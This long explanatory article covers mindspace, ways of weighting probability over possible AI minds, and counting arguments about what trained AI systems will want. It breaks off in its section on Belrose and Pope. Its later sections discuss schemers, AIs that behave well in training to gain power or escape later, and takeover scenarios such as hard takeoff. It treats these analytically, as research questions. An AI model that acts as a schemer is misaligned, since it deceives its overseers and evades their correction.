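# Mindspace and the probability of building a particular kind of AI mind

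## What mindspace is

Mindspace, sometimes called mind design space, is the set of all possible minds. It includes the minds of people and other animals, any minds that exist on other planets, minds that evolution could have produced but didn't, and every artificial intelligence (AI) that someone could in principle build. Here, a mind is any system that models its surroundings and steers towards outcomes, whether or not it is conscious.

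The idea comes up mostly in arguments about AI. If human minds occupy a very small part of mindspace, then an AI need not resemble a person, and intuition is a poor guide to what it would want. Some writers also infer from the number of possible hostile or alien minds that people will probably build one. Critics answer that people do not pick minds at random, because they choose the data, the training method and the purpose, and discard systems that fail. Writers also disagree about how much attention a terrible mind deserves if it is possible but very improbable.

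### Sloman's structured space

The phrase goes back to the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, who published "The structure of the space of possible minds" in 1984. Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman began by pointing out that infants differ from adults, dogs and mice differ from chimpanzees, and two identical computers differ once they run different programs. He thought it hopeless to look for one major boundary between things with minds and things without. He wrote that the space has many divisions and is neither a continuum nor a dichotomy.

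A division in this sense is an all-or-nothing difference. Sloman listed several: whether a system works serially or in parallel, whether anyone can reprogram it, whether it can model other minds, and whether it can postpone a goal. A thermostat acts on its one goal immediately. A system that can postpone a goal and return to it has an extra mechanism, which adjusting a thermostat's dial cannot create. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by the mechanisms behind them. He told Ball that others had largely ignored his thinking on the subject. Ball disagrees and reports that several leading AI researchers credit the paper with a catalytic effect.

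Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, credits the phrase to Sloman in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) and asks where in the space consciousness occurs. He leans towards thinking that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. He also expects that the capacities people group under that word can exist separately, so someone might build an AI that is aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering. If he is right, how capable a mind is does not determine what it feels, and we can define a mind in terms of modelling and steering without settling whether it feels anything.

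### Yudkowsky's map

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of mindspace is the one that entered the debate about AI risk. He wrote *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) in reply to people who asked him what AIs would be like. He called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class. Humans form one because they all share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers nearly every other kind of mind, and Yudkowsky compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

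He then asks the reader to picture a map of mindspace with nested regions, each containing minds that share some property. All human beings fit into a tiny dot, because the members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ much. The transhuman region surrounds the dot and contains minds that may be far cleverer than ours and that we would still recognise as people. The posthuman region is wider and contains whatever a transhuman mind might grow up into. The rest of the map contains minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman.

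Mindspace is part of a larger space of optimisation processes. An optimisation process is anything that reliably pushes towards outcomes of a certain kind, and it need not be a mind. Natural selection is the standard example of one that isn't. It produces complicated organisms through mutation, reproduction and death, with no model of what it is producing. Yudkowsky suggests more tentatively that AIXI also falls outside mindspace. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which no real computer could run.

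The map is only a sketch. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes a different description that Yudkowsky published in 2008, in which the human circle sits inside a slightly larger circle of all biological life and the transhuman and posthuman regions do not appear. The drawing conveys that humans are a small and closely related group among possible minds, but it would be a mistake to read proportions off it, because nobody has measured any of these areas.

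### The trillion-bit argument

Yudkowsky mainly warns against generalising over all of mindspace, and he supports this by counting the possible descriptions of minds. Suppose a complete description of a mind fits into a trillion bits (125 gigabytes), each of which is a 0 or a 1. Each bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so a trillion bits allow 2 to the power of a trillion, a number about 300 billion digits long.

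The claim "all minds do X" has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be false, since a single mind that does not do X refutes it. "No mind does X" has just as many chances to be false, since a single mind that does X refutes it. "At least one mind does X" has 2 to the trillionth power chances to be true, since it needs only one example. Yudkowsky concludes that we should be slow to say that all minds do something, or that none do. He thinks people make such claims because they imagine themselves in the machine's place, ask what they would do, and treat the answer as a law about minds.

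The argument assumes that a string of bits can describe a mind. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, explains why one might accept this. If minds are wholly physical, an accurate simulation of a human or animal mind is possible, and that simulation is a program. Every program is a string of binary digits, which can be read as a whole number. So each mind has its own number, though many numbers correspond to no mind.

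It follows that minds can be put in a list, and Yampolskiy offers a short proof that the list is infinite. Given a mind whose favourite number is N, one can make a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on forever. This infinity may not matter much, since two minds that differ only in a favourite number are the same for almost any practical purpose. For anyone hoping to survey the space, a second result seems to me more informative. In theory, one could produce every mind by going through the whole numbers in order and keeping those that encode one, but Henry Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for telling from a program's text whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Yampolskiy gets around this by putting an arbitrary time limit on each test, so the test will sometimes be wrong.

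Many strings describe no mind, so 2 to the trillionth power is an upper limit on the number of minds of that size. But even if only one string in 10 to the billionth power described a working mind, the number of minds would have about 300 billion digits.

A reader commenting under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* raised a more serious difficulty. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so no mind of a trillion bits can do so either. That generalisation has 2 to the trillionth power chances to fail, yet it always holds. The chances are not independent, and where logic or mathematics rules something out, a larger number of candidates does not help. The commenter granted that this example is true of everything and so not specific to minds, and added that any input changes a mind's state, which is not true of a rock.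 Yudkowsky's wording leaves room for such cases, since he claims only that a mind exists somewhere for "almost any kind of logically consistent property".

With that repair the argument is sound, but it shows only what is possible. "At least one mind does X" is true whether a laboratory builds that mind next year or nobody ever builds it. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* restates the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices instead of a trillion bits, and adds that one can still ask what most minds are like. It also suggests that if most minds turn out to have some unwelcome property, designers may still be able to find one without it. Saying how probable any of these minds is requires a weighting, a rule that gives each region of mindspace its share of the total probability, and the count of possible minds does not supply one.

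### Two complaints from readers

Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky meant by a mind. The essay includes human thought among minds, excludes evolution, and leaves AIXI's status open, but gives no test for deciding. The commenter proposed dropping the word and asked why a safe AI would have to be a "mind". The complaint is fair. A usable test is whether something both models and steers. A dog passes, and natural selection fails because it models nothing. Thermostats are a borderline case because it is debatable whether a temperature reading counts as a model. Sloman would have expected borderline cases, and the trillion-bit argument does not depend on them.

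The other complaint concerns Yudkowsky's use of biology. He opens with ATP synthase, an enzyme that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. Evolution conserves such parts because so many other parts come to depend on them. He then says that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Phil Goetz, who agreed that the space of minds is very large, replied that the enzyme is a building block, like a Lego brick, and that very different things can be built from the same bricks. In a parody of the argument, he noted that the word "the" appears in English poems, novels and legal documents, which hardly shows that two works of literature from different countries might differ more than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu.

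A defender answered that Yudkowsky's point was about history: evolution locks old parts in place, but AI designers have no such constraint, so AI designs need not form a family. Someone else asked why two foreign works could not differ as much as *Hamlet* and a menu, and the reply was that they could but usually don't. That seems about right. Yudkowsky wrote "might", so the petunia line holds as a statement of possibility. But the enzyme gives no reason to expect that any two AIs people actually build will differ that much, particularly if their builders copy one another's methods.

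### Possible, buildable and likely minds

In June 2012, a LessWrong user, MinibearRex, reopened discussion of the essay. In the thread under MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, a commenter named stcredzero wrote that the range of possible AIs may be practically boundless, but a few tens of thousands of researchers can produce only a limited number of them in the near future. Even a small number of AIs could vary widely. Another user, Maelin, agreed that some designs are too complex or too alien for anyone to build soon, but knew of no compelling argument about whether the AIs within reach would overlap much or little with the minds that evolution can produce.

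The question separates two sets that talk of mindspace easily runs together, and a third is needed besides:

- **Possible minds** are all the members of mindspace. The trillion-bit argument is about these.
- **Buildable minds** are those that people could make soon, with the knowledge, computers and money they have or will shortly have.
- **Likely minds** are those that people probably will make. The edge of this set is a matter of convention: one might draw it round the regions that together carry 95 per cent of the probability.

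Any competent programmer could easily write a chess program that tries to lose, but few will, because hardly anyone has a use for one. Such a program is buildable but unlikely to be built. The set of possible minds includes it, along with an enormous number of programs that no one will ever find. Evidence about possible, buildable or likely minds may therefore be of very little use in judging the other two groups. Even if someone proves that a cruel mind is possible, engineers may not know how to build it, or may know how and never do so.

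A later commenter on Yudkowsky's essay guessed that the first AIs of general ability would fall in a small region around human minds, since culture forms much of a human mind and a machine could absorb the same culture. Another replied that a wolf cub brought up among Einsteins does not become an Einstein. What a mind can learn depends on the machinery that does the learning. Both points are about which minds people will build, not how many minds are possible.

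### Probabilities

A probability distribution gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. For a fair die, it gives each face one sixth. For AI, the possibilities might be regions of mindspace, and the numbers might express how likely the next system is to fall in each region, given the evidence.

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. Suppose 100 laboratories each build one AI. Forty train theirs on human writing, and 30 of those 40 systems can hold a conversation. Of the other 60 systems, 5 can. The probability that a randomly chosen system can hold a conversation is 35 per cent. Given training on human writing, it is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, and without such training it is about 8 per cent. Someone who knows how a laboratory trains its system should use the conditional figure.

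### How people make a neural network

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed rule to the total and passes the answer on. Engineers choose the arrangement, called the architecture, but they do not choose the weights one by one. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them.

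Training needs a measure of error. A computer runs the network on some examples, computes the error, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

This is gradient descent. The computer repeats it a very large number of times, and the accumulated small steps produce the final network.

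For a language model, the long first stage is pretraining. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its output is itself a conditional distribution. The higher the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the smaller the error. To keep the error small across an enormous body of writing, the network has to learn grammar, a great many facts, and something of how people reason and behave.

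Developers then change the network's behaviour by post-training. They may train it further on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training usually starts from the pretrained weights, so it alters a network that pretraining has already shaped.

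An architecture defines a region of mindspace, and each setting of its weights is one candidate mind in that region. A network with 62.5 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes a trillion bits to write down, so Yudkowsky's figure is a realistic size for a language model. Training starts from one setting and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces error, rather than picking at random from the 2 to the trillionth power possible settings. In pretraining, those adjustments depend on text written mostly by people.

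The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses the same picture to compare AI with animals. In *The space of minds*, he describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in a large space, and traces it to the pressures of survival, reproduction and social life. In an interview excerpted on Willison's weblog, he says that AI starts at a different point because it is trained to imitate human data, and he calls the results "ghosts" or "spirits" to distinguish them from animals. He says developers could make them somewhat more animal-like over time, and he thinks they should.

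## Why "most minds" needs a weighting

Anyone can check the claim "most people in this room are left-handed" by counting heads, because the room holds a finite number of people and everyone agrees to count each person once. Counting doesn't work for "most possible minds do not care about human welfare", because Yampolskiy's proof implies that there are infinitely many possible minds, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to count each program, each setting of a neural network, or each distinct way of behaving as one mind.

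Even without that disagreement, the share of programs with a given property depends on the order in which they are listed, because there are infinitely many of them. The same is true of whole numbers. In the usual order, every second number is even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of any long stretch is even. Each program has its own whole number, so reordering the programs can change their shares in the same way.

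Counting possible minds can't show whether most of them care about human welfare. If one program cares about human welfare, adding useless instructions to it produces infinitely many that do. The same method, applied to a program that doesn't care, produces infinitely many that don't. The programs in the two groups can be paired one to one, so neither group is larger.

### Spreading probability over programs

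A weighting gets round this. "Most minds are X" then means that the region of minds with property X has more than half of the total probability. The fairest-looking weighting would give every program the same probability, p. A two-line proof shows that no such weighting exists:

If p is greater than 0, any collection of more than 1/p programs has a total probability above 1. If p is 0, the probabilities of all the programs add up to 0 instead of 1.

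The second line relies on the standard rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected that rule, and without it one can give every program the same probability. But many different ways of assigning probabilities then satisfy the remaining rules, and they differ even on simple matters such as the share of numbers that are even.

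Another way to make the set finite is to cap the length. There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits and 8 of three, so 8 of the 14 strings of up to three bits have the maximum length. In general, 2^N of the 2^(N+1) − 2 strings of up to N bits have exactly N bits, which is more than half. With Yudkowsky's trillion bits as the cap, more than 99.9 per cent of the strings are within nine bits of it. Doubling the cap would move nearly all the probability to strings about twice as long, so the choice of cap, perhaps made only for convenience, determines how long a typical mind is.

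A typical string of this kind also has no pattern. There are so few short descriptions that no fixed method can shorten even one string in a thousand by more than ten bits. So a uniform draw over strings is possible, but it mostly yields noise about as long as the cap allows.

### The principle of indifference

Treating all the strings alike applies the principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named. In Keynes's version, quoted in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015), if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, each has an equal probability relative to that knowledge. The rule works well for dice and coins because their faces are alike in every way that affects the throw and everybody agrees on what the alternatives are.

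Nobody has supplied a list of alternatives for minds, and the principle of indifference gives different probabilities for different lists. A friendly AI has a probability of one half if the alternatives are "friendly" and "not friendly", but one third if they are "friendly", "indifferent" and "hostile". Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, says that the principle has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory and has a history of apparent paradoxes. He builds a system of inductive logic partly to give it a rigorous formulation.

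The best-known of those paradoxes comes from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its three corners touch the circle. Now pick a chord at random, a chord being a straight line that joins two points on the circle. What is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? Each side of the triangle lies half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. Bertrand gave three answers:

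- Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius at random, then a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
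- Pick the midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

One method spreads probability evenly over the chord's endpoints, another over its midpoint's distance from the centre, and the third over the circle's area. An even spread over distances crowds midpoints towards the centre, because the inner half of the radius covers only a quarter of the area. The radius method therefore gives 1/2 and the area method 1/4.

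The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the problem did have one right answer. He argued that because the question doesn't specify the circle's size, position or orientation, changing any of these should not change the answer. Jaynes described each chord by its midpoint. In Drory's account of the calculation, the symmetries of rotation and size leave a family of distributions with one free number, q. The probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, so q = 1 gives 1/2, q = 2 gives 1/4, and other positive values of q give every other answer between 0 and 1. Jaynes then required the answer to stay the same when the circle is moved, which left only q = 1. He also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords they made fitted his answer of 1/2.

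Drory objects that the effect of moving the circle depends on how one makes the chords. A thrown straw lies along a line that is independent of the circle, so moving the circle changes where it cuts the line. With other ways of selecting a chord, the same three symmetries lead to different equations, and Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers this way. On his account, the straws did not independently confirm Jaynes's reasoning, because Jaynes had already built straw-throwing into the mathematics.

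*Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle of indifference and argues that Bertrand's problem has a unique solution. The defence requires that the question be unambiguous and that one apply the principle at the level where the random selection really happens. This is closer to Drory's position than it sounds, because he also needs to know the procedure before he can give a number. The paper and Drory disagree about whether Bertrand's wording already specifies the procedure, but that hardly matters for AI, since "a random mind" specifies even less than "a random chord".

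### Three weightings of AI minds

People who talk about most possible AIs usually have one of three weightings in mind, often without saying so.

The first weighting is by program length. Suppose a computer reads a long random string from the left, runs the first complete program it finds and ignores the rest. A program of L bits begins one string in every 2^L, so an even draw over long strings favours short programs, and each extra bit halves a program's probability. Two programs that differ in length by 50 bits, or about six characters of ordinary text, differ in probability by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. If specifying a concern for human welfare takes even slightly more code than specifying a wish for paper clips, this weighting makes the paper-clip mind far more probable.

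The result depends on the programming language, however. A program written in one language can run in another through an interpreter, a second program that translates it. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, moving to the other language adds at most 1,000 bits to any program. That is negligible next to a program of a trillion bits, but it can change the probability by a factor of about 10^301. One could even design a language in which a single bit stands for a complete and benevolent mind, which would then get half of the total probability. Such a language would be absurdly contrived, and it's reasonable to prefer a plainer one. But if one mind's program is 50 bits shorter than another's in one plain language, it need not be shorter in a different plain language.

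Weighting by volume starts from a network architecture instead of a language. It counts every setting of the network's adjustable weights equally, so a region's share is the fraction of settings that fall in it. Researchers have measured these shares, and simple functions seem to take up a very large part of the volume in large networks.

Volume also depends on the choice of description. A single weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below one half 50 per cent of the time. If an engineer instead stores the square root of the weight and draws that uniformly between 0 and 1, the weight falls below one half about 71 per cent of the time. The possible networks are the same in both cases, just as the possible chords were.

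The blogger Gyges adds in *Counting Arguments and AI* that drawing from this weighting amounts to setting up a very large network and never training it, and that such a network outputs nothing or white noise. This is right about a draw from all possible settings, but it leaves open what fraction of the settings that produce a capable mind also produce a friendly one.

A third approach counts behaviours, since what a system does is usually what matters. Two networks that give the same output for every input count as one, however many settings produce that behaviour. A system that answers yes or no to each combination of ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 cases to answer, so there are 2^1024 possible behaviours, or about 10^308. If all of them are equally likely, each answer is like a separate coin toss, and someone who has seen 1,023 of the answers still knows nothing about the last one. A developer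 could then learn nothing about an untested case by testing others, and learning from examples would be impossible.

Gyges describes a closely related result, the No Free Lunch theorems, according to which any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems when every problem has equal weight. In practice, some algorithms are much better than others because the problems people want to solve resemble one another and are not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

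### A network with nine settings

A very small network makes the difference between these weightings exact. It takes one number x, multiplies it by two weights in turn, and outputs y:

y = w1 · w2 · x

Each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are nine settings. Five of them include a 0, which makes the output always 0. Of the other four, two (1, 1 and −1, −1) give y = x and two give y = −x. The program-length column below uses a language in which y = 0 is written as the single bit 0, y = x as 10 and y = −x as 11.

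| Behaviour | Settings that produce it | Share with settings equal | Share with behaviours equal | Share by program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 5 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| y = x | 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| y = −x | 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Whether most of these networks ignore their input depends on how we weight them. Five of the nine settings ignore it, but only one of the three behaviours does. Weighting by program length gives a tie, and a language that gave the one-bit name to y = x would cut the share of y = 0 to a quarter. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and no further fact about the nine settings would show that one column is the true one.

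Now suppose that a developer wants y = x and keeps only networks that output 1 when the input is 1. This test eliminates the behaviour that had the largest share of the settings and leaves only y = x, which now has probability 1 in every column, so the weighting no longer matters. If the developer instead tests only an input of 0, all three behaviours output 0, all nine settings pass, and the shares don't change. More generally, when two minds would both pass every test, their relative odds still depend on the weighting, or on whatever process produced the candidates.

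### Bertrand's paradox and AI goals

A 2026 LessWrong post applied Bertrand's paradox to arguments about what a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) would want. It criticized the counting argument, which infers from "more possible minds have property X" that "the mind that is built will probably have X". In the version it criticized, the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny part of a vast space of goals, so an AI's goals will probably be incompatible with human survival unless there is good reason to think that training selects strongly for friendly ones.

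The writer replied that such an argument spreads probability evenly over goals without justifying that choice. Describing a complicated mind by its goal alone is like flattening the globe onto a map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and the apparent share of friendly minds may likewise be a result of how minds are described. The writer was equally sceptical of optimists and pessimists who claim to predict what future systems will want, and did not conclude that AI is safe.

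One reader complained that this would undermine all probabilistic reasoning about new situations. The writer answered that they were claiming only that the rules for updating a probability on evidence don't determine the initial probability, and that counting is not a particularly good way to choose it. Another commenter proposed a bet in which you win a billion dollars if AI spares everyone and lose one cent if it doesn't, and the outcome affects you in no other way. Anyone sane would accept, so they have at least a rough probability in mind. The writer conceded this, I think rightly. We still need a probability despite Bertrand's paradox, which shows only that we can't derive one from ignorance alone.

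The critic mainly argued that the choice of weighting hardly matters, because almost none of the many ways to spread probability over minds give much of it to minds that value human happiness. The writer called this "a counting argument about counting arguments", and that reply succeeds against the argument as the critic worded it. For any fraction between 0 and 1, some weighting gives such minds that share. Saying that almost all weightings give them a small share requires a weighting over the weightings, and choosing that one raises the same problem.

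A better argument for the critic would be to take a few weightings that nobody designed with friendliness in mind and check how common friendly minds are under each. The critic partly made this argument by imagining a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a quadrillion layers. Some fraction of the possible settings of its parameters would produce a superintelligence, and the critic expected a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. Making friendly ones common would take a lot of very specific information. The writer accepted this as a more reasonable starting point than the critic's earlier example, a version of AIXI with a randomly chosen goal. Nobody has calculated the fraction, but the critic's guess is plausible, because caring about human beings in particular is a specific goal and nothing in a bare architecture refers to them.

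The writer answered with an example about legs. Of all the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the writer supposed, very few would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. Someone who reasoned only from that count would expect intelligent animals with legs to be almost impossible, but natural selection produces them readily. Gyges makes the same point against creationists, who calculate that a working protein would arise by chance once in 10^77 or 10^150 attempts. Gyges compares this calculation to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody's legs are a mile long. Selection does not have to find the protein in one attempt. For example, the proteins with which people see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so evolution could get one by altering the other.

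Selection can quickly overcome a low starting share. If a property begins at odds of one to 10^15 and each round of selection doubles the odds, fifty rounds bring it to about even. The critic's illustrative figure for a friendly mind among random superintelligent networks was one to 10^9999. Reaching even odds from there would take about 33,000 doublings, but training a large network can involve far more steps than that, so a property that starts out this rare could still become common.

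But selection has to favour the property in question, and the analogy with legs is weaker here than it seems. An animal that walks badly tends to leave fewer offspring, so evolution selects directly for the ability to walk. Developers test what an AI does, and a mind with a different goal may behave the same way for as long as anyone is checking. Some of their tests may be like inputs of 0 to the small network. The writer allowed for this, claiming only that nobody really knows how hard it is to create a process that reliably selects for "don't kill us".

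So the critic can still hold that friendliness needs specific information from somewhere, and the writer can still hold that a low share of friendly minds before selection does not determine the share afterwards. Training data written by people contains a great deal of specific information about human beings and what they value, though a mind can know what people value without sharing it. The critic's estimates, described as the first numbers that came to mind, already include much of this effect. They start at odds of one to 10^9999 and rise to about 20 per cent after pretraining on human text and perhaps 50 per cent after post-training. The critic also said that almost all the work is in finding out how the details of training change the odds. The writer agreed that a count is some evidence, and that it should count for less the further it is from how people actually train these systems.

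## Counting arguments about what an AI will want

People who expect most possible AIs to be dangerous are usually thinking about goals. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- An AI at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.
- Few of those goals are good for people.
- Nothing in the way developers build AI selects strongly for those few.
- So the AI that developers build will probably have a goal that is bad for people.

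If goals can vary independently of intelligence, a brilliant AI with a terrible goal is possible, but not necessarily probable. Even if good goals are rare, showing that a bad one is probable requires some estimate of how likely each possible goal is to arise. Most of the dispute is therefore about which goals the developers' methods favour, how strongly they favour them, and whether a bad goal could get past them.

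### The orthogonality thesis

The premise about intelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictured intelligence and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point of the graph. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

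Bostrom argued that a very intelligent mind would not necessarily discover what is right and then want to do it. He thought the orthogonality thesis holds even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays. This man may be irrational, but he could still plan extremely well. Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

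The thesis is about what could exist "in principle". In a footnote, Bostrom added that it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent AI a chosen goal, including one that respects people. That difficulty is a worry, but a developer who aims at a good goal and misses hasn't picked a goal at random. Bostrom also thought people could often predict an AI's goals. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they chose. If they copy a human brain, the copy may keep that person's motives. And some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence, are useful for so many final goals that we can expect an AI to have them without knowing its final goal.

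He claimed that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was reasonable if he was imagining a programmer who writes the goal down. It is less clear for a network that learns from human writing, since no one writes down its goal.

Gyges accepts the orthogonality thesis as roughly correct but objects to what some writers have added to it. Gyges quotes a passage that starts from the size of mindspace and then predicts how a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would behave. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and the thesis does not imply that anyone will generate one randomly. Gyges accuses Yudkowsky and his keener readers of claiming that disaster is nearly certain and then, when challenged, retreating to the claim that it is possible. This complaint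 is fair against anyone who has no further reason to expect disaster, but the later versions of the argument offer one.

### Goertzel's random mind

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel drew the line between possible and likely in a 2010 essay carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He was writing about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Yudkowsky's organisation, where Goertzel himself had held the title of Director of Research. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to a belief common there: anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably bring the human race to an end. He couldn't find a clear argument for it in print, so he put one together from four claims he had met in discussion:

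- A random mind from the space of all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift into having no respect for them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- Unless the AI began with a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

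Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, although he wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with other beings. He disagreed more with the other three. He noted that human values have changed a great deal over time, and he thought they looked robust. He expected progress towards any hard takeoff to be gradual, and he had no strong view about how an AI would turn out if it seemed friendly but had not been proven so. Pointing out that something scary is possible, he wrote, "is a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

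One can accept the claim about random minds and still reject the Scary Idea, because developers don't draw minds at random. The claims about fragile values and hard takeoffs are supposed to explain how a mind that started close to human values could end up far from them. Nobody can establish these claims by counting minds, because they are about how minds change. Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics, and decide what to do next from what they learned.

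### Schemers

Newer counting arguments take into account that training selects among possible minds, so they include only those that would do well in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the best-known version in his long report *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training because doing so serves a hidden goal of its own. In Carlsmith's definition, it behaves well in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and want something that extends beyond its current task.

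Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, where a reward is a score that training tries to increase. An AI will do well if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins. These are all fairly specific goals. But a schemer might want as many paper clips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness. Whichever it wants, it can reason that it should collect coins for now, so that training doesn't change its goal, and pursue that goal once it has more freedom. In this sense, more schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

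He doesn't rely on this argument because it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the minds that score well. He compares it to arguing that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Even if there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio he made up, 100 steps of gradient descent could cancel that advantage if each step halved the number of candidates. But the steps would have to rule out schemers in particular, which may be difficult because a schemer is trying to score well.

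Carlsmith sees some pressure against schemers. A schemer has to work out why it should play along and has to keep checking for chances to escape, and this extra reasoning may hurt its performance. Developers could increase this disadvantage by giving the AI less time. Training also penalises a schemer's goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward, until the AI understands its situation well enough to hide the goal.

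Carlsmith is more persuaded by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some strong additional reason to think that training avoids schemers. He compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the ratio alone doesn't make Chinese food ten times as likely, because Bob may prefer Mexican, but the number of restaurants is still relevant. Similarly, an AI might play along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that idea much less weight because so few goals would lead to it.

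He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, and suspects that he may take schemers seriously partly because the people around him do. He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming the AI is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

The hazy argument gives weight to kinds of mind as well as to individual minds, so its result again depends on how one lists the alternatives. Treating the four kinds in the gold-coin example as equally likely would give schemers a probability of one quarter, while treating "schemer" and "not a schemer" as equally likely would give them one half. Carlsmith uses neither method to reach his figure.

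### Many ways to do well in training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a broader version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online material answers the question of why an AI would aim at anything other than what its developers trained it to aim at: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." This can be a problem even if the AI is not deceiving anyone, because two minds might behave alike on every training example and then act very differently when they meet something new.

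That much is true, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, which Gyges quotes: an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". If so, no choice of data, tests or training method would raise the probability of a good outcome to a noticeable level. But the data and the tests determine which minds pass, and the training method affects how likely each of those minds is to be the one produced. Supporting "no matter how it was trained" would require evidence about a wide range of training methods, which the number of minds that could pass does not provide.

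Gyges finds the same reasoning in the book's discussion of an AI that lets people live. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to alter people drastically, as humans turned wolves into dogs, because unaltered humans would not be its favourite among all the things it could make. As Gyges says, the number of bad possibilities is a fundamental obstacle only if we sample goals at random and have no structure to guide the search.

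### A parody about addition

The most thorough attack on these arguments is AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published in 2024 in reply to Carlsmith. They applied the strict counting argument's reasoning to a question with a known answer, whether neural networks overfit. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones, and generalises if it does well on both.

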